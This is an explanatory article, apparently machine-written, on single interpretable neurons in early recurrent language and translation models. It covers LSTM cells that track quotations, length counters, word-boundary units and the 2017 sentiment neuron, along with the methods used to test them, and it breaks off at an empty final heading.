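# Single interpretable neurons in early neural language and translation models

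## Recurrent networks and what it means for one neuron to carry a concept

A neural network turns its input into vectors of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and a neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of such a vector. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers found neurons in language and translation models whose values followed a single human concept, such as whether a product review was favourable, whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, or whether a verb was in the past tense. The models were recurrent neural networks, which read text one character or word at a time and carry a memory forward from each step to the next. When one neuron carries a concept, a researcher can read it as a single number and may be able to change the model's behaviour by changing that number. The researcher would first have to find the pattern if the concept were spread over hundreds of neurons.

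### Predicting the next character or word

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained a network on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters, with 87 distinct ones. At each step the network receives one character and scores each of the 87 that might follow, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, to give the character that actually came next a higher probability. Next-word prediction works the same way.

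The training text is unlabeled, so any concept that appears inside the network is there because it helped prediction. In an early demonstration, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network on artificial sentences built from a lexicon of 23 items. Nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a verb, or as singular or plural. The trained network still predicted singular verbs after "boy" and plural verbs after "boys". In a longer sentence such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network can predict "feed" over "feeds" only if it retains the plural of "boys" through "Mary chases".

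### The LSTM, and a cell that remembers a quotation

The simplest recurrent network computes a fresh vector at every step from the current input and its own previous vector. Old information fades easily in such a network, and training struggles to link an error to a cause many steps back. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to ease that problem. It keeps two vectors, an internal memory (the cell state, c) and a gated version of it that the rest of the network sees (the hidden state, h). Two equations update them:

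c_t = f ∘ c_(t-1) + i ∘ g

h_t = o ∘ tanh(c_t)

- c_t is the memory at step t, and c_(t-1) is the memory one step earlier.
- f is the forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory stays.
- g is the candidate, new content between -1 and 1.
- i is the input gate, which sets how much of the candidate enters the memory.
- o is the output gate, which sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state.
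- tanh squashes any number into the range from -1 to 1.
- ∘ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

The network computes each gate by taking a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state, then applying a sigmoid function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. The gates multiply coordinate by coordinate, so each memory cell has its own three gates. This gives individual units a distinct role in an LSTM that they need not have in other networks.

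One cell can remember whether the text is inside a quotation. In this example, the opening and closing marks differ. The forget gate receives a weighted sum of 10 on ordinary characters and -10 on either quotation mark, while the input gate receives 10 on an opening mark and -10 on everything else. The candidate is 1 on an opening mark and 0 otherwise, and the output gate stays at 1. For the text *she said “yes” and*, the rounded values are as follows.

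| Character | f | i | g | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the space after "said" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| opening mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| y, e and s, each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| closing mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the space before "and" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The memory lasts because the forget gate is a sigmoid of 10, which is about 0.99995. After 230 characters inside a quotation, the cell still holds 99% of its value, whereas a forget gate of 0.9 would leave 12% after only 20 characters. Straight quotation marks look the same at both ends, so they require one more weight, a strong negative connection from the cell's own previous output to its input gate. A mark then writes a 1 when the cell is at zero, and when the cell is on, the mark clears it without writing a new 1.

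The cell also needs a connection to the output to affect prediction. If the weight from the hidden state to the closing mark's score is 5, that score rises by 3.8 inside a quotation, which multiplies the odds of a closing mark against any other character by about 45. Karpathy and colleagues call writing down such toy weights "a simple exercise". It was an open question whether training on real text would produce anything similar, and they went on to find cells in trained networks that track quotations.

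### Translation with an encoder and a decoder

Translation models of the period joined two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the source sentence and produced a hidden state for each word. The decoder then wrote the translation one word at a time, as a language model would, predicting each word from its own state, the words already written and a weighted average of the encoder's states. A mechanism called attention recomputed the weights for every target word, according to how well each encoder state matched the decoder's current state. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, reproduce a figure of these weights from the 2014 paper by Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced attention. The figure shows a soft alignment between English and French words, and the order changes where French puts the noun of "European Economic Area"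 first. A neuron in such a model may belong to either network, but an encoder neuron can influence the translation only through the states that reach the decoder.

### Local and distributed codes

The toy quotation cell is a local code, in which one neuron, or a few, carries a concept. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, contrast local with distributed codes, using definitions from a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. A local code gives each entity its own computing element, while a distributed code represents each entity by a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Whether a code is local or distributed depends on which entities are considered. In a well-known model of reading, a layer with one unit per letter and position is local for letters but distributed for words, since "time" activates four units, each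 of which also helps represent other words.

A distributed code can be as exact as a local one. Let q be 1 inside a quotation and p be 1 inside a bracket, and let two cells hold A = q + p and B = q - p. When A is 1, the text may be in either a quotation or a bracket. But (A + B)/2 always equals q, and the next layer can compute it with two weights. Such a weighted combination, read as a single quantity, is called a direction. Training rewards good prediction, and a network can predict equally well with either code.

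Elman argued for distributed codes in language. The localist rule of "one node/one concept" fits badly with a network of fixed size, because sentences can have several subjects or agents and the designer can't know in advance how many nodes to set aside. It also requires clear-cut categories, which language often lacks ("apple pie" is a word in some respects and not in others). Elman then looked for grammatical number among the network's 70 hidden units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The second such direction marked the number of the main subject. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, the network's states differed along this direction through the relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which number no longer mattered. This is good evidence of a direction for number, but it doesn't rule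 out a single unit that also marked number, since the analysis was not a search for one.

Neuroscientists have had the same dispute over the "grandmother cell". Konorski predicted in 1967 that single neurons would represent complex things such as faces. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) traces the term "grandmother cell" to Jerry Lettvin in 1969. In Lettvin's story, as Discover (2009) retells it, a surgeon removes all of a patient's "mother cells". The patient still remembers the blintzes of every Thursday night but stares blankly when asked who cooked them. Most neuroscientists came to treat the idea as a joke. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tried to revive it in 2009, defining a localist scheme as one in which "a given unit (neuron) codes for one familiar thing" and a researcher can interpret that unit's output without looking at other units.

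Plaut and McClelland reply that the recordings cannot support this conclusion. In one study, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face among 27, but it might also have responded to faces that the experimenters didn't show. They cite an estimate that each neuron in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, responds to between 50 and 150 different objects. They also question what counts as "one thing". People recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, so recognition cannot depend on a neuron for that slice, and a neuron for toast in general would lose distinctions that sometimes matter. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers answers that the theory was only ever about familiar items. Much of the disagreement is about how exclusive a neuron has to be. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age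 of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) requires only that a localist unit respond most strongly to one meaningful category, and allows weaker responses to related ones.

Recordings from patients awaiting epilepsy surgery have since revealed neurons that are selective but don't respond exclusively to one concept. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe one that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga place such cells in small, partly overlapping groups, which is closer to a sparse distributed code than to a grandmother cell.

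Whether a single unit carries a concept is easier to settle in artificial networks, because a researcher can record every unit on any input and delete any unit. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden units to repeat three-letter words. Networks that handled one word at a time learned distributed codes, as did a network that recalled lists drawn from only 30 words. A network that recalled lists drawn from 300 words developed units selective for 23 of the 30 letter codes. They argue that several distributed patterns held at once blend into an ambiguous mixture, and that a large vocabulary makes the mixture too ambiguous to separate. The same design can produce either kind of code, depending on the task. Even in the network with selective letter units, about 14% of all units were highly active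 for any given word, so a large number of active units is not evidence against a local code.

### Four ways to test a neuron

The easiest test is to look at activations. A researcher runs text through the network, colours each character by one neuron's value and looks for a pattern. The toy cell would be active between quotation marks. This is a good way to form a hypothesis, but the examples viewed may not be representative. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete but, on a wider sample of text, turned out to be general sport neurons. Inspection by hand also works poorly when a code is spread over many units. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) found that visualisation alone did not explain how their recurrent network did arithmetic, so they trained classifiers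 to test specific hypotheses about what it stored.

Such a classifier is now usually called a probe. The researcher freezes the network, collects its activations on labelled text, and trains a simple model to predict the label from one neuron or from many. High accuracy on new text shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. If the toy cell's output weight were set to zero, the cell would still track every quotation perfectly, but no prediction would depend on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that real networks can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing in the same way. Belinkov and Glass cite a translation study in which a probe predicted tense correctly from the sentence encodings about 90% of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. A probe can also learn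 the task by itself instead of relying on what the network represents. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) addresses this problem with control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label. A probe that learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones is probably memorising words.

Researchers who want a short list of neurons often train the probe with L1 regularisation, which adds to the probe's error a constant times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Shrinking a weight by a given amount reduces this penalty equally however small the weight already is, so a neuron that helps only a little ends with a weight of exactly zero. The common alternative, L2 regularisation, penalises squared weights, so a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. Suppose neuron A carries a signal at strength 1 and neuron B carries the same signal at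 strength 0.8. To recover the signal at full strength, L1 gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, while L2 gives them weights of about 0.61 and 0.49. The L1 list is shorter, but it leaves out B, which holds the same information, so part of the sparsity comes from the penalty rather than the network.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* sets the number of neurons directly and compares accuracy as that number grows. For a concept such as "living female soccer player", accuracy might be low with one neuron and high with three if the network has separate neurons for living, female and soccer.

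Ablation tests whether the network needs a neuron. The researcher removes the neuron, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and measures what gets worse. If errors appear on sentences that involve the concept and not on others, the network depends on something that neuron supplies. The comparison with other sentences matters because the neuron may rarely be at zero normally, and an unusual value can disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the concept.

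A deletion that causes no failures is harder to interpret, because other units may compensate for the missing one. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues deleted their letter-selective units one at a time. Without unit 152, which was moderately selective for the letter "i" (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect), the network failed on every word containing "i". Unit 155 was almost perfectly selective for the same letter, at 0.99, but deleting it caused no failures. They suggest that unit 152 may have compensated for the loss. The network could also do without the one unit selective for "x", so they infer that it had a distributed code for "x" as well. Across all the units that switched on for a letter, deletion caused failures on words containing that letter 25% of the time, and almost never on words without it. Many of the units therefore mattered, but selectivity was a poor guide to which ones. A harmless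 deletion also doesn't refute a local code, since most localist theories of the brain assume several redundant copies of each dedicated unit.

Setting a neuron means overwriting its activation with a chosen value while the network runs. If the toy cell is switched on in the middle of ordinary narration, the closing mark should become far more likely. A change in the predicted direction shows that the neuron can drive the behaviour. Setting can reveal an effect that ablation misses, because a back-up that replaces a removed neuron may not cancel a strong signal from it. Belinkov and Glass describe an early intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018, which changed an LSTM's hidden activations rather than one chosen neuron. Nudging the activations towards the correct grammatical number improved the network's choice of verb, and the effect lasted through the sentence. Giulianelli and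 colleagues did not report whether the model became worse at predicting text in general, which matters because an intervention that improves one behaviour may damage others.

Some neurons from which a concept can be read are also neurons the model uses. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranked neurons by three methods and then modified the top ones. The ranking made without a probe was not the best for predicting labels, but it picked out neurons that the model relied on more than those picked by the two probe-based rankings. Setting a neuron to a value far outside its normal range can change the output through connections that hardly matter on ordinary text, so the size of the value needed is part of the result.

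## Neurons that track quotations, length and word boundaries, 2015 to 2019

Karpathy and colleagues looked for real counterparts of the toy quotation cell in character models of two texts. One was *War and Peace*, which is almost entirely English prose. The other was about 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, which is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks that open and must later close. The researchers trained LSTMs with one to three layers on each text and examined the cells of the best ones.

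### Cells in character models

Karpathy and his colleagues found the interpretable cells by eye, colouring each character of a passage by one cell's value, from red at -1 to blue at +1. In the *War and Peace* network, one cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly with each character until the line break, so its value indicated the position in the line. Another switched on inside quotations. In the Linux network, some cells switched on inside comments and quoted strings or inside the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The paper gives no count of the cells that could not be interpreted, but Karpathy himself estimated that roughly 5% of cells had learned something interpretable.

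In one passage, the quotation cell held its state for about 230 characters, which is surprising given how the network was trained. The training procedure adjusts the weights by tracing each prediction error back through earlier steps, and Karpathy and colleagues cut that trace off after 100 characters. An error at a closing mark therefore could not directly improve the handling of an opening mark 150 characters earlier. The researchers suggest that such cells form on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then work on longer ones too. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. It also fits the course of training, during which the network's predictions first resembled those of a model that uses only the last character, and later those of models that use the last two, three and four.

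Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was above 0.9, and found several cells whose forget gates almost always exceeded that value. They call these cells nearly perfect integrators, meaning that the cells add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. The 0.9 threshold is a loose test of this, because a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 forgets quickly. To keep even half of a value for 230 characters, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997, unless it renews the value along the way.

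They did not delete any cell or set its value, so they could not say whether the network relied on the ones they had found. They compared the whole network with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. Lines in *War and Peace* break about every 70 characters, so the previous break is usually outside the 20-gram model's window, and the LSTM gave line breaks a clearly higher probability. With closing braces in the Linux code, the LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace lay within 20 characters. Its advantage was large up to distances of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The network evidently used information from well beyond 20 characters back. The line-length cell is an obvious possible source of some of that information, but other cells may have carried it as well.

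### Counting words in a translation

A translation decoder also has to stop at the right point. Older statistical systems favoured translations that were too short, because each added word multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. Their builders corrected this with a tuned length bonus. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, observed that neural systems needed no such correction and looked for the units responsible.

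They first studied a network with only four LSTM units, small enough to examine completely. It learned to copy strings of the letters a and b from 2,500 training strings of up to nine letters. One unit was a counter. Its cell value fell by about 1 for each letter the encoder read, so a seven-letter string might leave it at -6.99. The value then rose by about 1 for each letter the decoder wrote, and the network ended the string when the value reached zero.

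This makes a convenient stop signal because the rest of the network receives the cell value only through the tanh. The tanh of -7 and the tanh of -3 are both within 0.005 of -1, so the tanh barely changes for most of the count. It is then -0.96 at -2, -0.76 at -1 and 0 at 0, so it changes fastest just as the string is about to end.

The counter also explains the network's mistakes. On unfamiliar strings of up to 14 letters, the network sometimes mixed up an a and a b but never got the length wrong. Given 28 b's, it wrote 27, because the unit's steps were not exactly 1 and the discrepancies added up. Even without an intervention on the unit, these errors are fairly good evidence that the network was using the counter. But another unit's value also depended on the string's length, along with the number of b's in it.

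Shi and colleagues trained the full-size system to translate English into French on about 12 million sentence pairs. It had two layers of 1,000 units and no attention, so the decoder received the source sentence only as the encoder's final state. They ran test sentences through the encoder and, at each of 143,379 words, recorded every cell value and the number of words read so far. They then fitted a linear regression, which predicts the word count from a weighted sum of cell values, using the weights that minimize the squared errors. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in word count that the weighted sum accounts for.

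To find small groups of units, they used beam search, which keeps several promising groups at each size and tries adding one more unit to each. These are the results for the second layer:

| Units used | R² |
|---|---|
| unit 109 | 0.894 |
| units 109 and 334 | 0.936 |
| best three found | 0.942 |
| best seven found | 0.955 |
| best ten found | 0.958 |
| all 1,000 | 0.981 |

Unit 109 alone accounts for most of the variation in the number of words read so far, but its errors are not small. If that number had a standard deviation of 10, predictions from unit 109 would typically be off by 3.3 words, and predictions from the whole layer by 1.4. Each unit added later improves the predictions only slightly, so the rest of the information is spread over many units.

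Ranking units by their individual scores can mislead, because units that predict length well by themselves often carry the same information, and a weaker unit can add more to the group. In the first layer, all the units together reached 0.990. The ten with the best individual scores reached 0.868, while ten that beam search chose as a group reached 0.969.

All these scores are for the English input. For the French output, Shi and colleagues plotted units 109 and 334 during one translation. The two units behaved similarly but not identically. The probability of ending the sentence jumped from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 0.998, rather than rising gradually as a count would. Shi and colleagues concluded that the two units contribute to the decision to stop but do not form a simple switch. They did not delete either unit, so the size of the contribution is unknown.

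A cell can also count even when the count is of no use to the network. If its forget gate stays near 1 and it receives a similar small input at every step, its value will track the number of steps. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) report results in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence* that suggest this may happen in practice. They trained small LSTMs, with 64 units each, on text in many languages and found memory cells that tracked the number of words read. No gate or hidden-state unit did so strongly, which is expected for the hidden state because tanh squashes its values. They also found length-sensitive cells in a network trained only to judge the sentiment of a sentence, a task in which counting words has no obvious value.

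Researchers later found position neurons in other translation models and have continued to study length in transformers, the architecture that replaced recurrent networks. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, applied regression to several transformers and changed the length of summaries by scaling a few units. They describe the 2016 translation study as failing to find single units related to length, which understates its result for unit 109. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports lengthening and shortening a model's answers by adding or subtracting a single direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku and could predict the character count from a weighted sum with an R² of 0.985. But the count lay along a twisting curve in six dimensions, so a high R² doesn't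 establish that a network stores a quantity as a single number.

### Word boundaries in text with spaces

A character model predicts spaces as well as letters, so a unit that is active at the ends of words may only be predicting spaces. Qian and colleagues had found hidden units in English, Indonesian and Czech models that responded to spaces. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found a unit that seemed to do something less obvious than respond to or predict spaces.

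Their LSTM had 256 units and learned from 7 million characters of English Wikipedia. They listed the five contexts that produced each unit's most extreme values, and recognised a pattern in about 40 units. That is a larger share than Karpathy's 5%, but both figures depend on what a reader finds meaningful. One unit responded to closing punctuation, and another to word beginnings that are likely to continue with "-tion", such as "accommoda".

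A third, which Kementchedjhieva and Lopez call the word unit, peaked at the ends of words. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", where a complete word had appeared but no space followed. It did not peak after a closing bracket, where a space is very likely. Across the whole training set, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability the model gave to a following space was only 0.08. They therefore think that the unit marks the end of a familiar sequence of letters. The low correlation is good evidence that the unit was not just reflecting the predicted probability of a space. The evidence for their own reading is weaker, because it comes from example sentences and they give no overall figure for how well the peaks match word endings.

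They also trained a second network on the model's hidden states to divide words into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of proposed boundaries that are right with the share of real boundaries found, and has a maximum of 100. The network scored 68.9 where the first part could stand as a word, as in "drink+ing", and 27.6 where it could not, as in "dis+like". It also wrongly divided "antenna" after "ant". The model therefore seems to have learned most of what it knew about morphemes from where words end, which fits the behaviour of the word unit. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez considered themselves "lucky" to have trained a model with such a readable unit, and they warned that other character models might not have one.

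### Word boundaries in text without spaces

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained character models on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with the spaces removed, so a unit that tracked word boundaries could not be predicting spaces. It could still help predict the next letter, because which letters are likely depends on whether a word has just ended.

Hahn and Baroni took 10,000 positions in the text, labelling the half at the end of a word 1 and the rest 0, and computed the correlation of every hidden unit with these labels. The best LSTM units reached 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. With a thousand units and 10,000 positions, chance alone would produce a maximum of only about 0.03 or 0.04. An early version of the analysis counted only correlations of at least 0.70, and no units qualified. Hahn and Baroni looked further after a reviewer encouraged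 them to.

To test how well a single unit could identify boundaries, Hahn and Baroni built a classifier with one adjustable number, a threshold. The classifier marks a boundary when the unit's activation is on one side of the threshold. They compared it with a classifier that has a weight for every unit in the hidden layer. One test used ordinary running text and was scored by F1. In a harder test, half the positions were boundaries, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The words in this test did not overlap with those in the classifiers' training examples, so memorising particular words didn't help. Hahn and Baroni also ran everything on plain recurrent networks, which have no gates.

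| Network | Best unit's correlation | Running text, one unit (F1) | Running text, all units (F1) | New words, one unit (% correct) | New words, all units (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 0.58 | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| LSTM, German | 0.69 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| LSTM, Italian | 0.57 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Plain, English | 0.40 | 65.6 | 90.5 | 65.9 | 76.8 |
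| Plain, German | 0.46 | 70.4 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Plain, Italian | 0.46 | 71.3 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 75.9 |

On running text, one LSTM unit comes within five to seven points of the whole layer. On new words, the gap widens to 12.5 points in English, but in German the single unit does slightly better than the full layer. The full-layer classifier also has access to the boundary unit, so it probably scored lower because it had to fit about a thousand weights with only 1,000 training examples. If so, the full-layer scores on new words are probably too low in all three languages, and more of the boundary information lies outside the best unit than the table suggests.

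In English, the plain networks' full layer scored almost as well as the LSTM's on running text, 90.5 against 93.0, but their best single unit was 22 points behind the LSTM's best. Much of the same information was present in the plain networks but spread over more units. This would be expected if the LSTM's separate gates for each cell encourage local codes. But the plain networks were also worse at predicting text after the same 72 hours of training, and they did worse on new words even with all units, so the gates may not fully explain the difference.

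"Word boundary" only approximately describes what these units track. The English unit marked a break inside "co-produced", and another after "but" in the surname "Buttrich", where the network could not yet know how the word would continue. The Italian unit did not peak inside "in seguito a", a fixed phrase meaning "following". In German, Hahn and Baroni examined the 30 sequences that the one-unit classifier most often failed to divide. Of these, 24 were common combinations such as "bis zu" ("up to"), and three were city names such as Los Angeles. The classifier also split off "haupt" ("main"), which begins many German compounds, and split "sie" ("she") from "sieben" ("seven"). Many of these errors make linguistic sense, and Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit responds to several kinds of linguistic boundary. Scoring the unit against the spaces in printed text therefore understates how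 regular it is.

Finding such units in three more models, trained on text without spaces, makes it less likely that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez were just lucky. But neither study deleted the units it found, so neither shows that a model depended on them.

### Which properties had a cell of their own

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built a tool for searching through units, which gave them a broader view of how common readable ones were. A user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool lists the units that stay above it throughout the phrase. It then finds other passages in which many of the same units are on. They tried the tool on many networks and found that single units in text models rarely had a clear meaning, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas.

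Other grammatical information appeared as patterns over groups of units. In a word-level model of the *Wall Street Journal*, selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" brought up only other noun phrases. When Strobelt and colleagues plotted the sets of active units, noun phrases were separated from verb phrases. Single units were much easier to read in a model of chord sequences from rock and pop songs. Some switched on at the start of a familiar progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when the progression varied in length. Strobelt and colleagues connect this to the regular long-term structure of the music.

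Karpathy and colleagues noticed a failure that fits the same pattern. If their LSTM could not predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared in a passage, it almost always failed in the same way the second time. Remembering the spelling of a recent name requires storing much more information than remembering whether a quotation is open, which is a single yes or no that the network can store in one cell.

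Quotations, comments, indentation, line position and sentence length can each be represented by one number that mostly stays constant or changes in small, regular steps, which suits an LSTM's memory. Word boundaries occur every few letters, so the number that marks them changes faster. Except perhaps for sentence length, each of these properties also helps predict the next character or word, so training encouraged models to track it. Tracking them requires little information about what the text means.

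## The sentiment neuron, 2017

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. Sentiment is harder to track than quotation marks or line lengths because whether a review is favourable depends on what its words mean.

The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to turn sentences into useful vectors without labelled data. An earlier method, skip-thought vectors, trained a network on books to predict the sentences before and after a given one, but its vectors did worse than supervised systems at tasks such as classifying reviews. Radford and colleagues suspected that such models were too small and that novels were the wrong text to learn from, so they focused on sentiment and chose a training corpus full of it.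 They worked with bytes (an ordinary English letter is one byte) partly because nobody knew whether such a low-level task would produce high-level concepts.

The corpus held 82 million reviews from 1996 to 2014, totaling 38 billion bytes, or about 460 bytes per review. The network went through it once, in stretches of 256 bytes. Its memory carried over from one stretch to the next, but the training procedure traced errors back only within a stretch, much as in Karpathy's models. Training took a month on four GPUs, at 12,500 characters per second. A year later, Puri, Kirby and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size in four hours on 128 newer GPUs (*Large Scale Language Modeling*, 2018).

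The finished model reached 1.12 bits per byte. This measure is the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next byte. A model that always gave the correct byte a probability of 46% would score 1.12.

### The multiplicative LSTM

After trials with smaller models, Radford and colleagues chose a variant called the multiplicative LSTM, which learned faster than a plain LSTM of the same size. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) introduced the design. It combines the LSTM's ability to store information undisturbed with the multiplicative recurrent network's ability to change how it processes its memory according to the character it has just read.

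A plain LSTM computes its candidate g by adding a contribution from the current character to one from the previous hidden state:

g = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1))

The multiplicative LSTM first multiplies the two contributions together, and then uses the product in place of the previous hidden state:

m_t = (P x_t) ∘ (Q h_(t-1))

g = tanh(W x_t + V m_t)

- x_t represents the current character.
- h_(t-1) is the previous hidden state.
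- m_t is the new intermediate vector, with as many coordinates as the hidden state.
- W, U, V, P and Q are tables of weights that the network learns.

The same substitution applies to the input, forget and output gates, and they all share one m_t. The memory and hidden state then follow the same two equations as in a plain LSTM, so each unit still has its own three gates.

For each character, P x_t is a list of multipliers, one for each coordinate of Q h_(t-1). Suppose one coordinate of Q h_(t-1) is 0.5 when the text so far is favourable and -0.5 when it is not. If that coordinate's multiplier is 4 for a full stop and 0.1 for the letter "e", then m_t is 2 or -2 at a full stop but only 0.05 or -0.05 at an "e". Through this coordinate, the earlier text strongly affects the network at the end of a sentence but has almost no effect in the middle of a word. A plain LSTM gets some of this flexibility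 from its gates, but within each weighted sum a character adds the same amount whatever came before.

Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, expected this flexibility to help a network recover when an unexpected character leaves its memory in a poor state. They compared it with a two-layer plain LSTM on a large file of mostly English text and markup. The multiplicative network scored 1.42 bits per character and the plain one 1.53. Both did about equally badly on the most surprising tenth of characters. On the character right after a surprise, the gap between them was 0.22, twice the overall gap, which supports the idea that the multiplicative network recovers better.

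The extra table Q gives the design 1.25 times as many recurrent weights as a plain LSTM with the same number of units. The sentiment model had one layer of 4,096 units, so its five recurrent tables held about 84 million weights.

### From a review to a short list of neurons

To turn a text into a vector, Radford and colleagues set the network's memory to zero, ran the text through it and took the cell state after the last byte. They then applied tanh to each of the 4,096 values, which put them between -1 and 1. Line breaks separated the training reviews, so the researchers first replaced any line breaks in the text with spaces. Otherwise the network might have treated a new paragraph as a new review and cleared its memory.

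Their probe was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers and passes it through a sigmoid to get the probability that the text is positive. They used an L1 penalty because it did better than L2 with very few labelled examples.

That difference was a clue to how the network stored sentiment. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) had proved that the number of examples L1 needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, while with L2 it can grow in proportion to that number. In one of Ng's experiments, the classifiers learned from 100 labelled examples in which a single feature determined the label, apart from some noise. As Ng raised the total number of features to 1,000, the L1 classifier stayed accurate, while the L2 classifier's error rate rose towards 50%, no better than guessing.

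L2 fails here because it penalizes weights equally in all directions. If a researcher rotated the neuron activations so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons, an L2 classifier trained on those coordinates would make the same predictions. L2 therefore does not favor a solution that uses one neuron over one that uses a blend of hundreds. L1 does, which helps only if the useful information lies along a few individual neurons. L1's better performance on the review vectors suggested that the information was concentrated in this way.

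OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the L1 classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". When the team compared the weights, they found one unit that was highly predictive by itself. They also released the trained network in *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, so outsiders could look for the unit. In *Sentiment Neuron* (2017), Chada trained an L1 classifier on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and plotted the 4,096 weights. The weight for unit 2388 was by far the largest, and a few others were moderately large.

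The plot is good evidence that unit 2388 is the best single source of information about sentiment. We can infer little from it about how much sentiment information the other units hold, because L1 regularization drops units that only repeat a stronger one.

### Scores for all the units and for one

The network's best-known score, 91.8%, is on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, and comes from a classifier that could use all 4,096 units. The single neuron scored 92.30% on a different test, which used full-length film reviews from IMDB. For that test, Radford and colleagues fitted only a threshold on the neuron's value and classified each review by whether the neuron's final value was above or below it.

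| Test | All 4,096 units (% correct) | Single unit (% correct) | Best other system cited (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, positive or negative | 91.8 | not reported | 90.2 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, finer grades | 52.9 | not reported | 53.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.9 | not reported | 83.1 |
| Customer reviews of products | 91.4 | not reported | 86.3 |
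| IMDB reviews | 92.88 | 92.30 | 94.09 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.22 | not reported | 95.64 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 94.6 | not reported | 95.5 |
| Opinion polarity of phrases | 88.5 | not reported | 93.3 |

OpenAI's classifier beat an ensemble of 30 models on the Treebank. It needed only 11 of the Treebank's 6,920 labelled training sentences to match a convolutional network trained on all of them, and 232 to match the ensemble. Radford and colleagues did not use the Treebank's labels for individual phrases, which bring the total number of labelled examples to 76,961.

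The customer-review score calls for some caution because those sentences come from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with the training corpus, although the network was not given sentiment labels for them.

On IMDB, the neuron alone beat a strong supervised baseline built on short word sequences, which scored 91.87%. The neuron had not been trained on any IMDB reviews before the researchers fitted its threshold. Chada later skipped the fitting on Yelp, counting a review as positive whenever the neuron's value was above zero, and classified about 93.67% of reviews correctly. Someone had already used labels to pick this neuron out of 4,096 and to learn that high values meant praise, though Chada describes the method as working without any labels.

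### What a gap of 0.58 points means

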